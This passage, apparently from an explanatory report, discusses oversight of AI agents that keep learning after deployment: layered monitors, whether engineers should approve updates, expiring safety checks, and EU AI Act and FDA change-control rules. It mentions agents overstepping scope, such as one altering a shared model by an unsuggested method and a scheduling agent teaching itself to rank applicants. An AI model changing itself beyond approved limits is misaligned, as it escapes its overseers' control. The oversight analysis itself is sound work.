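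Sheth and colleagues suggest layered supervision, in which cheap automatic monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more expensive reviewers. They also suggest limiting how much an agent can change from one step to the next. The builder could base that limit on how many updates the reviewers have time to read. If they can read 60 a day, the agent could propose up to 60 and would have to choose the most useful ones. Some updates would be delayed, but the company would know that somebody had read each one.

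### Whether engineers should be in the loop at all

Liu and colleagues want agents to learn without engineers. They argue that the world contains too many unknowns for periodic retraining to keep up, and that people who meet something new at work ask a colleague instead of waiting to be retrained. An agent that does the same gets free training data as part of its job and becomes more useful the longer it works. Kaymak and colleagues add that retraining from scratch on all the old and new data takes a lot of time and computation, and they describe an agent that "takes full control" of its learning.

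An agent that learns without engineers still relies on its co-workers for labels. Its risk-assessment module can also learn from mistakes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a car that has often driven safely over shiny black patches, and then slips on one, should raise its estimate of the risk. They also warn that trial-and-error learning on the road would be very dangerous, because a car can't undo what it does.

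Their proposal has two weaknesses as an argument for learning without human approval. They expect such an agent to pick up some incorrect knowledge and say the agent needs a way to find and revise it on its own, but they acknowledge that there is little research on how to do this. They also want every module to keep learning, including the one that assesses risk. If a long run of good luck led that module to learn that something dangerous was safe, the agent would lose the caution that was supposed to limit its other mistakes.

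Sheth and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of *open-ended* agents. These are agents that keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. Their main argument is that a safety check expires. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from something the agent produces, A, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. A check can fail in this way:

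Rₜ(A at time t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(A at time t*) > ε, where t < t′ < t*

The agent produces acceptable output soon after the check, but not later. An approval is therefore valid only for a limited time, so the invoice agent's preset lists and permissions should have expiry dates.

Sheth and colleagues argue that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in open ones, in response to the view that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They accept that open-ended methods can make other systems safer, for example by generating unusual tests, but say that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Sceptics also argue that open-ended agents may be impossible to constrain without destroying what makes them useful, and that too much caution would delay benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly.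 They accept more freedom in art or games, and worry mainly about unconstrained agents where failures could be severe or irreversible.

Their claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third seems too strong. With test results, Yi and colleagues' students were both faster and more accurate, and their edits were no less novel. A company that already uses the best checks available does face this trade-off, but many companies don't use them.

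The two sides mostly have different agents in mind. The hotel robot learns one guest after another and is barely open-ended, since anyone who had watched it for a week could predict what sort of thing it would learn next. Irregular's agent changed a model that other services could depend on, using a method nobody had suggested. The case for removing engineers is strongest for an agent like the robot, whose designers have already limited what each lesson can change. PLDA, for example, can only move the averages of new classes, so the "full control" that Kaymak and colleagues describe operates within a preset list. As an agent gains more ways to change itself, its designers will have reviewed fewer of its possible lessons in advance, and the case for approval before release becomes stronger.

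Liu and colleagues don't measure how much harm wrong lessons would do without engineers, and Sheth and colleagues don't measure how much useful learning their safeguards would delay.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions for systems that keep learning after their provider has put them on the market or into service. Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while an agent that only processes invoices probably isn't.

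Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose a hiring agent has seen two poor hires from one college. It ranks that college's graduates low, so the company hires none of them, and the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. An agent that picks its own learning tasks can make this worse by asking managers only about the people they hired. One remedy is to have somebody independently assess a random sample of the applicants the agent ranked low.

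Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

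The provider of a self-directed hiring agent would therefore have to describe beforehand what kinds of things the agent may learn, though not every lesson, and how its performance may change. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "learns the names of new qualifications from the personnel department". A description like "learns whatever helps it choose good staff" would hardly limit the agent. If the agent chose a task outside the description, it would have to stop and let a person decide whether the change was substantial. Providers of hiring systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to check whether the description is narrow enough.

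Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company also takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. Suppose a company buys an agent to schedule interviews, and the agent teaches itself to rank applicants because managers keep asking whom to see first. The company could then be running a high-risk system without anyone having chosen to, which is a strong reason to restrict the agent's choice of learning tasks to a preset list.

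These high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start in August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay didn't change the obligations for Annex III systems, including human oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time.

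### What US rules require of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need to make a new submission to change a device's software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each.

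The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, including whether software or people will put them into effect.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

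The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. In the permission scheme's terms, the FDA gives prior approval once, to a preset list and its tests, and a plan can then allow updates without a new FDA decision on each. This saves reviewers' time, but the tests have to be good enough to replace a reviewer's judgment of each update.

An agent that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest scans might notice that it does badly on images from a new type of scanner. A plan could let it collect more of those images, retrain, and release the new version if it passes fixed accuracy tests. The agent couldn't freely choose whom to ask for the correct answers, because the plan would have to specify how the manufacturer establishes them, for example by having three radiologists read each scan.

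If the agent instead found an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs, it could still flag the scans and ask a radiologist what the pattern was. But diagnosing a new disease would probably take the device beyond its intended use, so the manufacturer would need a new authorisation before the agent could use what it had learned to diagnose patients.
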